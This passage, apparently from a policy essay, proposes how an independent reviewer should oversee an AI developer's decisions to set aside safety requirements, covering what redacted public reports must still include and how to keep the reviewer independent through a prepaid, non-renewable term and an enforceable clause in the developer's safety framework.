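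The developer could also follow every step but redact so much of the public report that nobody could judge the decision. Some redaction is necessary because details of the trick in Case A could help people repeat it. The reviewer should therefore see the complete log, and the public version should always include the date, the requirement set aside, the duration, the number of people who objected, whether the reviewer agreed, and the outcome. If the developer removes anything else, the reviewer should state whether the missing text would change a reader's view of the decision.

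These protections depend on a reviewer who is willing to annoy the developer. A non-renewable term of several years, paid in advance, would remove the reviewer's hope of being hired again. The developer could also write the clause into its published safety framework, which would let California's attorney general seek a penalty if the developer ignored it.
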